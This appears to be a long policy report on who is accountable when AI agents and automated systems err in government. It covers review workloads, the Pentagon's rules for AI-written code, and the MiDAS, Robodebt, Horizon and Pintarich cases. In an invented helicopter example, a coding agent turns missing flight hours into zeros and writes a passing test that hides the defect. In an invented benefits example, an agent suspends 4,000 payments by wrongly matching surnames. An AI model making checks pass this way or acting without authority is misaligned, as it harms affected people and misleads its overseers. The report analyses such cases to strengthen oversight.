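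Elish also examines the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in a vital tank, and the indirect reading misled the operators. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they took most of the blame while having limited control over its causes.

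Green has stronger evidence that reviewers miss errors than that review rules protect leaders. In the Detroit case, a leader blamed subordinates, but that doesn't show he would have faced consequences if no officer had been involved. Officials were blaming their juniors long before anyone used algorithms. Agents could make it easier to blame them, because permission requests can leave a log with one caseworker's name beside hundreds of approvals. A fair investigator would also need to know what was on her screen for each request, how many requests had come before it and how long she had to decide.

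### Can agencies design better review?

One remedy is to concentrate reviewers' time where errors do the most harm. Suppose that 2,000 of the 50,000 daily decisions stop or cut a payment. If 30 of the 40 reviewers check only these, each case gets just over six minutes. The other ten reviewers, at 17 minutes a case, can check 250 of the remaining 48,000. If a fault affects 50 of those cases, their chance of checking at least one of them that day is about 23%, down from 64%. This may be a sensible trade, given the harm a wrongly stopped payment can do. But the agency should sort cases by their consequences, not by the agent's confidence, because an agent that matches people by surname may well rate its matches as certain.

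Reviewers can also escalate doubtful cases to someone with more time and authority. If they pass on 1% of the 50,000 daily cases, the agency needs about 20 senior staff to handle those 500 cases at 17 minutes each. Cases that no reviewer doubts will never reach these staff, so some alerts should trigger automatically. A limit of 100 suspensions a night would have stopped the agent in the benefits example after it suspended 100 payments instead of 4,000. Whoever receives the alert must be able to halt the whole system, not just refuse one case. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* similarly calls for somebody who can suspend a deployment and who accepts responsibility when it goes wrong.

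To keep reviewers alert, Mitchell and colleagues suggest having them record their own view before they see the agent's, take turns reviewing and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also say nobody should review an agent whose output benefits them. Managers could plant known errors among the agent's decisions and count how many the reviewers catch. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could turn against staff. If an agency disciplined caseworkers for missing errors when the real problem was that they had only 20 seconds per case, it would create another moral crumple zone.

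Green would move the main check from individual decisions to the decision to use the system. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. It could start using the system only after public review and approval. The head of the 50,000-decision agency would then have to defend allowing 20 seconds a case before any claimant lost a payment. Agency heads are much better able than caseworkers to explain and justify their decisions, because they can commission tests, take months to decide and reject the system.

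Under this approach, an agency can still write a justification that nobody reads closely, and a claimant whose payment has stopped still needs a person who can restore it. An agent can also devise new methods, such as the surname rule, after the agency has won approval. The approval would therefore have to set limits, such as which data the agent may use to match people and how many payments it may suspend, and the agency would need new approval to change them.

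Planting errors would also help, because it tests whether oversight still works after the approval. If an agency promised that its reviewers would catch four in five errors, and they now catch one in seven, its head has a specific shortfall to explain.

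## Who answers for government software that AI has written?

Nobody approves each action a program takes once it is in service, so the best chance to catch a mistake in a program written by a coding agent is before anyone uses it. Under the US military's rules, the developers who used the agent answer for the code it wrote. But the rules don't specify who will question those developers, who may be answering for more code than they can read.

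### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), or Instruction 8430.01, sets the rules for almost all the department's software, from business systems to code embedded in equipment. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The instruction took effect on 8 September 2026 and exempts research and prototypes until they go into use.

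Developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of any code they generate or modify with AI. The department treats this code as "unverified input", which nobody should trust until someone has checked it. Using it does not absolve "the developer or the government" of responsibility for the result.

A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. All other AI-generated code needs the same or similar review and testing as handwritten code, including a check for logical errors and subtle bugs. The instruction does not specify that a person must do this. Teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

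Of the five conditions for accountability, the instruction supplies an actor, a standard and part of a record. It does not name a penalty or a forum where developers must explain themselves. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes the instruction to suggest that staff could be "on the hook" when things go badly. A commander or an inspector general could call them to account under existing powers, but would first need to find out what went wrong.

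### One defect, from request to crash

Suppose the US Army uses software to count the flight hours on each helicopter part. Mechanics must replace one rotor part after 2,000 hours, before metal fatigue can break it. Every night the software imports the day's flight records, and the import fails whenever a record is missing its hours. This example is invented, but programmers have mishandled blank entries for decades.

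A programme manager asks a developer to stop the import from failing on blank records, and the developer passes the request to a coding agent. The manager could have prevented the accident by adding that a mechanic must fill in any missing hours, and the written request would show that the manager left this out.

The agent makes the software count a blank as zero, and the import stops failing. If one record in ten is blank and those flights are of ordinary length, a part listed at 2,000 hours in the software has flown about 2,220. The agent also writes a test confirming that a blank counts as zero, and the test passes. The developer could have asked what happens to the missing hours. The agent log would show whether the developer did, and whether the agent had raised any doubt. The instruction requires a record of the model and its version, but that requirement does not mention prompts or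 logs. The instruction also requires that approved AI tools allow auditing, so a log may exist if somebody chose to keep it.

A person has to review and approve the change only if somebody has classified the import as safety-critical, which they might not do because it looks like bookkeeping. A reviewer who knew only programming would have seen tidy code with a passing test, but one who knew helicopters might have spotted the problem. Whoever decided what counts as safety-critical could also have stopped the defect by sending the change to the right reviewer. The classification, the approver's name and any comments would show what that person and the reviewer each did.

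A tester could have run a month of real flights through the software and compared the totals with the pilots' own logs. A security scan would not find the defect, because it is not a security hole. The instruction requires teams to document test findings and track them until someone fixes the problem, so the test records should show whether anyone compared the totals.

**Authorisation.** An authorising official accepts the risk of running a system on the department's networks. The instruction favours "continuous authorization", in which automated evidence continually supports the approval. It also directs officials to accept standard evidence from elsewhere in the department to avoid repeating assessments. The official may therefore have approved the software a year earlier and never seen this change. She could have required any change that affects the life of a part to come back to her,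 and the terms of her authorisation would show whether she did. The automated evidence could be entirely accurate, including the model's version number, and still not show that a blank meant zero.

A mechanic sees 1,900 hours on the screen and leaves the part in place, although it has flown about 2,110. The part breaks in flight and kills the crew. The mechanic could have checked the pilots' logs, but the Army bought the software so that mechanics would not have to.

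A human programmer could have made the same mistake, and every later step would have been the same. But the programmer would have had to decide what to do with the blanks, and an investigator could ask about that decision. The developer who used the agent may never have known there was a decision to make.

### Can developers check all the code they answer for?

Under Thompson's test, negligent ignorance is no excuse, and a developer who fails to read one change is negligent. It is harder to blame a developer who had far more to read than time allowed.

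Most of the evidence on this comes from public software projects, where programmers propose changes as "pull requests" that others can review before merging them into the main code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and counts recorded reviews on only about 39% of them. Of those reviewed, 59% had reviews from AI agents alone, 10% from people alone and about 31% from both. The paper notes that people may read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share with human review is probably higher.

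Projects seem to choose which of agents' changes to merge without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes by people, the rates were between 8% and 14% for every type of work. A bad test does not itself break the program, but it can make a defect look correct, as the agent's test did in the helicopter example. The study also found that the share of agents' changes merged without review was falling.

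AI reviewers can at best partly replace human reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 13 AI reviewers and found that, for 12 of them, on average less than 60% of comments were useful enough to act on. Projects merged 45% of the changes that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Part of the difference may arise because people choose to review the more promising changes.

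The evidence on reviewing time is mixed. In a survey reported by LeadDev, 29% of respondents said reviews took longer with AI, 24% said they were shorter and 47% saw no change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A team could absorb this modest increase per change if agents did not also produce more and larger changes. The software company Larridin relays figures from another vendor, LinearB, in which a quarter of AI-assisted pull requests had at least 408 lines, compared with 157 for unassisted ones. At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 80 minutes for the longer change and half an hour for the shorter.

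AI-written code also seems to contain more problems than human code, though most are minor. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, studied 470 pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in AI-generated requests and 6.45 in human ones, according to LeadDev. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found that 89.3% of the issues AI tools had introduced into public projects were "code smells", signs of poor design that make software harder to maintain. Only 6.0% were correctness errors and 4.7% were security problems. Models released since these studies may make fewer errors. But an error that isn't caught can spread, because agents imitate existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that each security flaw could become a template for new ones.

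The Pentagon's rule is fair to developers who can hold a change back until they understand it, but much less fair to those whose managers expect more changes than anyone could read. The instruction adds to that pressure by telling teams to "relentlessly identify and remove friction". Those managers control the volume, so they should have to explain why they set it so high. The words "the developer or the government" allow this, but an investigator would need figures to tell a careless developer from an overloaded one. The department already requires teams to measure how fast they deliver software, and teams could also record how many lines each person approved and how long that person spent on them.

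### A script that listed contracts to cancel

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an identifiable developer used AI to write a script, but it is still unclear who was responsible for what officials did with the results. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, on 17 March 2025. By the next day he had finished a first version of the script, using AI to help write it. ProPublica obtained the code and described it that June.

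The script gave an AI model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked it to label the contract "munchable" if the VA could do without it. The instructions exempted work that directly supported patient care, but did not explain how the VA operates or which services the law requires. The model labeled more than 2,000 contracts munchable, and ProPublica found that one of them was for internet service. The model also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were in public databases.

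Lavingia says he gave the list to VA employees and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". The VA described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. But many people inside the department told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

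This overlap is weak evidence that the script drove the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts, and if it had picked those at random, about 16 would have been on the script's list. The true overlap may be larger than two dozen, because the VA did not publish a complete list of the contracts it cancelled. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs later counted 655 cancelled contracts and found significant errors in the department's lists. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

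The known errors came mainly from Lavingia's instructions and his decision to use only the start of each contract, so the case doesn't show that AI writes bad code. Lavingia published a version of his code and explained it to reporters, including specific lines. He told them, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The officials who cancelled the contracts gave no comparable account, which shows how little a rule about developers can cover. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he talked to a magazine about his work, and there is no sign that anyone faced consequences for the errors.

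### When courts presume the computer was right

Official software caused serious injustice long before AI could write it. Horizon, an accounting system that Britain's Post Office installed in its branches, reported cash shortfalls that did not exist. According to the Law Gazette, between 1999 and 2015 courts relied on evidence from Horizon to convict more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting.

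A change in the law of England and Wales had made such evidence easier to use. Under a 1984 statute, a court could not admit a computer record without proof that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office wanted this rule repealed. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the change took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, explains that the presumption puts the burden on the person who disputes the record. A subpostmaster therefore had to give the court a reason to doubt Horizon, although the Post Office and its supplier held the evidence of its faults.

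The presumption remains in force despite the scandal. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it, but withdrew the amendment after the government indicated that it preferred to change court rules, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said that changing the rules would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. He also listed countries with stricter requirements for computer evidence, such as Germany, where systems must pass formal tests before a court can rely on their output.

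The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record that it approved draft changes to the rules on computer evidence, but only for ministers to discuss with members of the House of Lords. The committee worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. This concern is reasonable, since almost every prosecution now includes evidence from a phone or a database. But a court could require proof only when a defendant raises a plausible challenge, and order the prosecution to hand over its error reports. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect in October, did not include the changes, and the presumption that computers work correctly remained law.

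A similar presumption could hide the cause of the helicopter crash. The maintenance software shows that the rotor part was within its limit, so an inquiry that trusts the software may blame the pilots. Their families would have to give the inquiry a reason to doubt the software without access to its code.

AI-written software could make such a challenge harder, because the developer who appears as a witness may have approved the code without understanding it. It could also make the challenge easier, because the Pentagon's instruction requires test evidence and a history of how each program was built, and an expert could use an AI agent to search the code for faults. These advantages depend on a court or an inquiry ordering the military to disclose the records and the code.

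### When the vendor is protected from being sued

The pilots' families might instead sue the company that supplied the software. In the United States, the government-contractor defence can stop them. The Supreme Court set out the defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer had designed the escape hatch badly because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

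By five votes to four, the court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it can show three things:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The law protects the government from lawsuits over many of its policy choices, including how to balance safety against combat performance. The court reasoned that if injured people could sue the manufacturer over the same choices, the manufacturer would pass the cost back to the government in higher prices. Without the third condition, manufacturers would have an incentive to keep quiet about risks.

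If a contractor's coding agent had written the helicopter software, the defence would depend on who decided that a blank meant zero. If a government engineer had considered that rule and put it in the specification, the contractor would probably be protected, provided it had disclosed any danger it knew of. If the government had asked only for an import that did not fail, the agent would have made the choice, and the contractor would have a weak claim to the defence. If the specification had required an accurate count of flight hours, the software would not have conformed to it.

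A contractor may remain liable for AI-written code that officials signed off on without reading. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about Navy divers who died in a diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that a "rubber stamp" did not count as approval and that the government had to have made a real choice about the design.

The company that made the coding agent is also less likely to be protected if it sold the government a standard product. In the Supreme Court's example, an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open. The duty to warn is harder to apply to agents. An agent might note in its log that counting blanks as zero could understate flight hours, but people at the company might never read the note. *Boyle* requires warnings about dangers "known to the supplier", and a court would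 have to decide whether an unread note counts as knowledge.

The defence concerns claims by injured people, so the government can still enforce its contract or stop buying from the company. But it matters to military families because the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The instruction's statement that the government remains responsible does not change this, since only Congress can give people a right to sue the United States. If the contractor is protected too, the pilots' families cannot get damages from either, even if the agent log shows clearly what went wrong.

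## Can people wronged by an automated decision get a court to correct it?

Courts sometimes compensate people wronged by an automated decision, but slowly, and they rarely compensate everyone affected. A state computer system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and about 3,200 of them shared a settlement after nearly nine years of litigation. In Australia, a court approved the latest settlement over the Robodebt scheme in June 2026, eleven years after the scheme began. Both systems followed rules that people had written in advance, and neither was an AI agent. Even so, claimants struggled to find out what had happened, to find someone they could sue, and to win a remedy that covered other victims.

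### Finding out that software decided

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. When MiDAS flagged a claim as suspicious, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Certain multiple-choice answers, or a failure to reply, led automatically to a finding of fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

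Many people missed the deadline because they didn't know about the accusation. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an early ruling in a lawsuit over MiDAS, the plaintiffs alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts, many of them dormant, without giving the basis for suspecting fraud. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts the case of Teddy Broe, whom the agency ruled ineligible in July 2014. He wrote to the agency the following April to explain that he had not received its earlier messages. By then, the agency had charged him more than $8,000 in penalties and interest.

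Few of the people accused of unemployment fraud in Michigan appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) lists 62,784 fraud cases in which the claimant had not appealed and 4,955 resolved on appeal, or about 7% of the total.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". But an agency that believes its staff made the decision will not think it has to give this notice.

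### Is there a decision to challenge?

In judicial review, a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, so a government can sometimes defend itself by arguing that it made no decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer keyed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter agreeing to accept about $839,000, interest included. The officer did not read the letter before it was sent. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more interest.

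In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. They reasoned that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it outwardly. The officer had sent the letter but had not reached the conclusion, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

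Justice Kerr dissented. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter and signs a mistyped version without checking it, and said the signed letter would still count as a decision. If officials could disown a letter by saying they had privately intended something else, nobody could safely rely on one. He also warned that software was already making complex decisions without any human thought, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare.

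Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, so the *Pintarich* ruling stood (The Tax Institute, 2018). Some Australian statutes, including those on business name registration and social security, avoid the problem by treating a computer program's decision as the agency's own. The *Pintarich* reasoning matters most where no statute does this.

Under that reasoning, the agency in the invented benefits case could argue that it never decided to suspend the 4,000 payments, because no official had thought about any of them. Claimants could reply that a payment nobody decided to stop is still due. Pintarich could not make a similar argument, because the letter was in his favour and he needed it to count as a decision. But the claimants might have to make their argument in court, because a tribunal that hears appeals only against decisions might refuse the case.

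The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has defined a decision much more broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender rejected a woman known in the case as OQ, SCHUFA gave her her score but refused to reveal how it had weighted her data, saying the method was a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

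Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the credit agency involved, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

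This reasoning could apply to a government office where staff approve nearly everything an AI agent flags. A claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision, and the office would have to show how often its staff disagreed with the agent. Under the ruling, a country can still authorise such systems by law, but it must provide safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene and the right to contest the decision.

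The two courts reached different answers partly because the Australian judges had to determine whether an official had used a legal power, while the European judges had to determine how far a protective rule extended. The European test is easier for a claimant to meet because it depends on how the score affected them, not on what an official was thinking.

### Getting reasons

A claimant who is not given the reasons for a decision may be unable to show that it was wrong. The judges in the MiDAS litigation criticised a practice called income spreading, in which the system treated a person's earnings over a quarter as if they had been the same every week. Suppose a cook earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the remaining weeks. The system would record $500 of income for every week, so she would appear to have lied. Her payslips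 would show that she had told the truth, but she would need to know that the timing of her pay was the issue.

The CJEU strengthened the right to reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then decides what the customer may see.

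In the United States, claimants can rely on the constitutional right to due process, which generally entitles them to notice of an accusation and a chance to answer it before the state takes their property. The trial judge in the lawsuit against MiDAS's makers and managers considered the questionnaires too vague to meet this standard. But the plaintiffs sought damages from individual officials, so they also had to overcome the officials' immunity.

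### Can claimants sue the officials?

Qualified immunity protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time, which usually means a court had already ruled on similar facts. Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees over MiDAS. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused the officials immunity at an early stage of the case. It held that any reasonable official would have known that the state could not take people's benefits without notice and a hearing, and that using a computer made no difference.

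The trial judge then refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and dismissed the claims against all but two of the officials. Evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits they were still receiving. MiDAS had accused them after their benefits ended, and the state had taken their money months or years later.

These facts were decisive in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The court voted two to one to give the last two officials immunity, because no earlier case had clearly established that notices and appeals like these were inadequate. The majority wrote that it made no sense to let a program like MiDAS decide whether somebody had intended to commit fraud. But supervisors are liable only for what they did themselves, and the plaintiffs had not linked these two to many of the system's other faults. Claims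 against two of the contractors were still pending.

Judge Alice Batchelder dissented and would have sent the case to a jury. She wrote that the two officials "appear to argue their incompetence as an excuse". She thought the injury happened when the agency found the plaintiffs guilty, not when it later took their money, so the appeals came too late to remedy it.

The plaintiffs had warned that officials could escape liability by adopting new technology. The majority replied, "Technology has nothing to do with it", explaining that they would have ruled the same way if staff had done all the work by hand. That answer is reasonable for the notices, because people had drafted them. It would be less reassuring if an AI agent wrote a different letter to each claimant, because no official would have drafted the faulty letter and the claimant would have to sue whoever let the agent send letters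 unchecked.

### Who gets a remedy?

Grant Bauserman sued the agency instead of its staff, and relied on Michigan's constitution. In December 2014 the agency had told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and later returned the money.

His lawsuit took far longer than the correction. The state argued that he had sued too late, and a lower court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit ran from the date the state first took a person's property. This allowed the claims of Bauserman and Broe to proceed, but not that of a third plaintiff, Karl Williams. In 2022 the court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch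 of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The third would have kept an older test, under which she thought these plaintiffs could not claim damages.

The same year, the US Supreme Court nearly ended equivalent claims for damages under the federal constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). A claimant's chance of damages may therefore depend on which government used the software.

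In October 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle the lawsuit, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the class had about 3,200 members, so the settlement averaged $6,250 each before legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that all of them would recover more than they had lost. But the class was about 8% of the 40,000 people wrongly accused. It covered only people the state had made pay without a hearing (Michigan Public, 2023), and the court's rulings limited it further. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that the judge congratulated the lawyers on a full recovery for everyone they "were able to properly represent".

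The agency's own review reached many more people and ended more than six years before the judge approved the settlement. By August 2017 it had re-examined the 62,784 cases without an appeal and was refunding more than $20.8 million. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator, about 44,000 in all. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review.

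The courts still mattered despite these figures. The agency had stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, under growing criticism, and lawmakers had pressed for the review. But in a separate federal lawsuit that ended in February 2017, the agency formally agreed to keep staff reviewing fraud cases and to delay collecting money while an appeal was pending. Unlike *Bauserman*, which mainly compensated past claimants, that agreement protected future ones. The high reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that adding a person had corrected only part of the problem, although those cases may have been different to begin with.

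Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar mistake. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used annual tax records to estimate people's fortnightly earnings, and demanded repayment of benefits from those who seemed to have earned too much. The scheme affected about 450,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Some went without food, and some took their own lives.

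People who won their appeals escaped their debts, but the scheme continued for everyone else. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that this kind of averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in court, but it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so other people could not cite them.

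A class action over Robodebt followed in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later. It agreed to repay $751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to pay $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. In July 2023, a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to appeal against the settlement, and won another $475 million in compensation.

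The court approved this second settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, averaging $3,800 each, and those who missed the registration deadlines will get nothing from it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments were due to start in October 2026, while mid-2028 is the earliest that people who chose an individual assessment will be paid. The first settlement reached more people because the government refunded or cancelled debts directly. Getting compensation for the harm itself required a second lawsuit and evidence from a public inquiry.

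Few people faced consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. In March 2026 it found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, and the other had misled colleagues preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, according to *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent MP Kate Chaney. Neither finding concerned the demands for money that people did not owe. The commission cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister. It did not refer anyone for criminal charges.

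### What rules apply now?

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets requirements for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. They must also give people access to human review and an appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

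A claimant probably cannot sue to enforce the memorandum, because it is an instruction within the executive branch, not a statute. If an agency ignored it, the claimant would need to show that the agency had also broken a statute or violated the Constitution. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or state governments, so it would not have applied to Michigan's MiDAS system.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classifies as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Public bodies will have to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights, register their use and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. People will also be able to demand an explanation of the system's role. These duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027, and until then claimants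 must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the high-risk classification depends on a system's intended use, not on whether it is an agent. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. The old rule allowed significant automated decisions only in a few circumstances. Organisations can now make such decisions more freely, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards apply when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". An agency could therefore argue that a caseworker's quick approval was meaningful, and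 the claimant would need evidence of what the caseworker did.

### What would an AI agent change?

Robodebt's victims could sue together because the government had used the same unlawful method on all of them. An AI agent may reason differently in each case. It might stop one person's payment because it misread a letter and another's because it wrongly matched two surnames, without any written rule that a court could strike down for everyone. The trial judge in *Cahoo* refused to let the plaintiffs represent a class, partly because due process claims depend so heavily on individual facts. That case involved a fixed program, and the facts would probably vary more with an agent.

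Claimants whose cases involve different errors might still be able to sue together over the procedure. In *Bauserman*, the state had taken money from all the class members without a proper hearing, so they did not need to show that MiDAS had made the same mistake about each of them. If an agency let an AI agent suspend 4,000 people's payments without warning, all of them could make the same complaint about procedure, whatever the reason for each suspension. A court could then order the agency to restore the payments and reconsider each case. This approach would not help people who received proper notice and a hearing but still got a wrong decision.

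An agent could also leave better evidence than a clerk. The tax officer in *Pintarich* could not explain how the crucial sentence had got into his letter. He said there were "hundreds of template letters around", and the court had no evidence of which one he had used. An agent's log could have recorded the template, the data and when the interest was added. An expert could also rerun the case with one fact changed to test whether that fact affected the outcome, which nobody can do reliably using a clerk's memory.

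The test would work only if the agency had kept the log and could still run the same version of the model. The expert would also need to repeat the test many times, because an agent may give different answers to identical cases. The claimant would need a court to order the agency to hand over the material, and a person who has lost a few hundred dollars in benefits is unlikely to be able to pay for that litigation alone.

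## Can auditors and legislatures find out what an AI agent did?

Auditors and legislatures have a better chance than a claimant of finding out what an AI agent did, because they can often get files that a claimant would have to sue for. They still need the agency to have kept a log that an outsider can follow, and to hand it over. Governments have published detailed advice on keeping logs, but getting the records can be harder. In an audit that ended in September 2026, six US agencies gave Congress's auditors incomplete answers or none.

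### What must an agent log contain?

Suppose an auditor picks one of the 4,000 payments that the agent suspended in the invented benefits case. The payments database shows that the claim's status changed at 2:14 a.m. The agent log should show which tool made the change and which records the agent had read, here the claimant's declaration and a stranger's tax return. It should preserve those records as they stood that night, because someone may have corrected them since. The auditor also needs the manager's request, any standing instructions and the agent's script, since the other records don't show why the two people's files were linked.

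The auditor then has to connect the change to people. The log should record which official gave the agent the task and what legal power that official was using, since a manager allowed to investigate claims may have no authority to suspend them. If someone approved the suspension, the log should record who did and what they saw. It should also include the exact model version, because a newer version may not repeat the error.

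The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends recording an agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions. An auditor can use that reasoning as a lead, but not as proof of why the agent acted.

A log that records everything may be too long and repetitive to use, and it can expose private data. The Government of Canada suggests recording the name of each tool the agent uses, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent passed to the tool. It suggests keeping the actual values only when oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. In the benefits case, the shorter log would show that the agent matched people by surname and date of birth, enough to reveal the flaw. The agency would need the actual values to find out which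 stranger's tax return the agent had linked to each claimant.

### Which agent acted, and with whose permission?

If several agents use a manager's login, the database will attribute all their changes to the manager. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, verified with cryptographic keys, and listing the agent and its authorised roles in a register. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the register. The Government of Canada wants departments to pause or reassign an agent when its human owner leaves.

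An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and high-impact permissions should expire quickly. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do. They also help investigators, who, when examining suspended payments for example, can rule out every agent that lacked permission to suspend them. The allied agencies also say that agents must not change their own permissions. When one agent delegates work to another, the log should show who granted the permission and when it expires.

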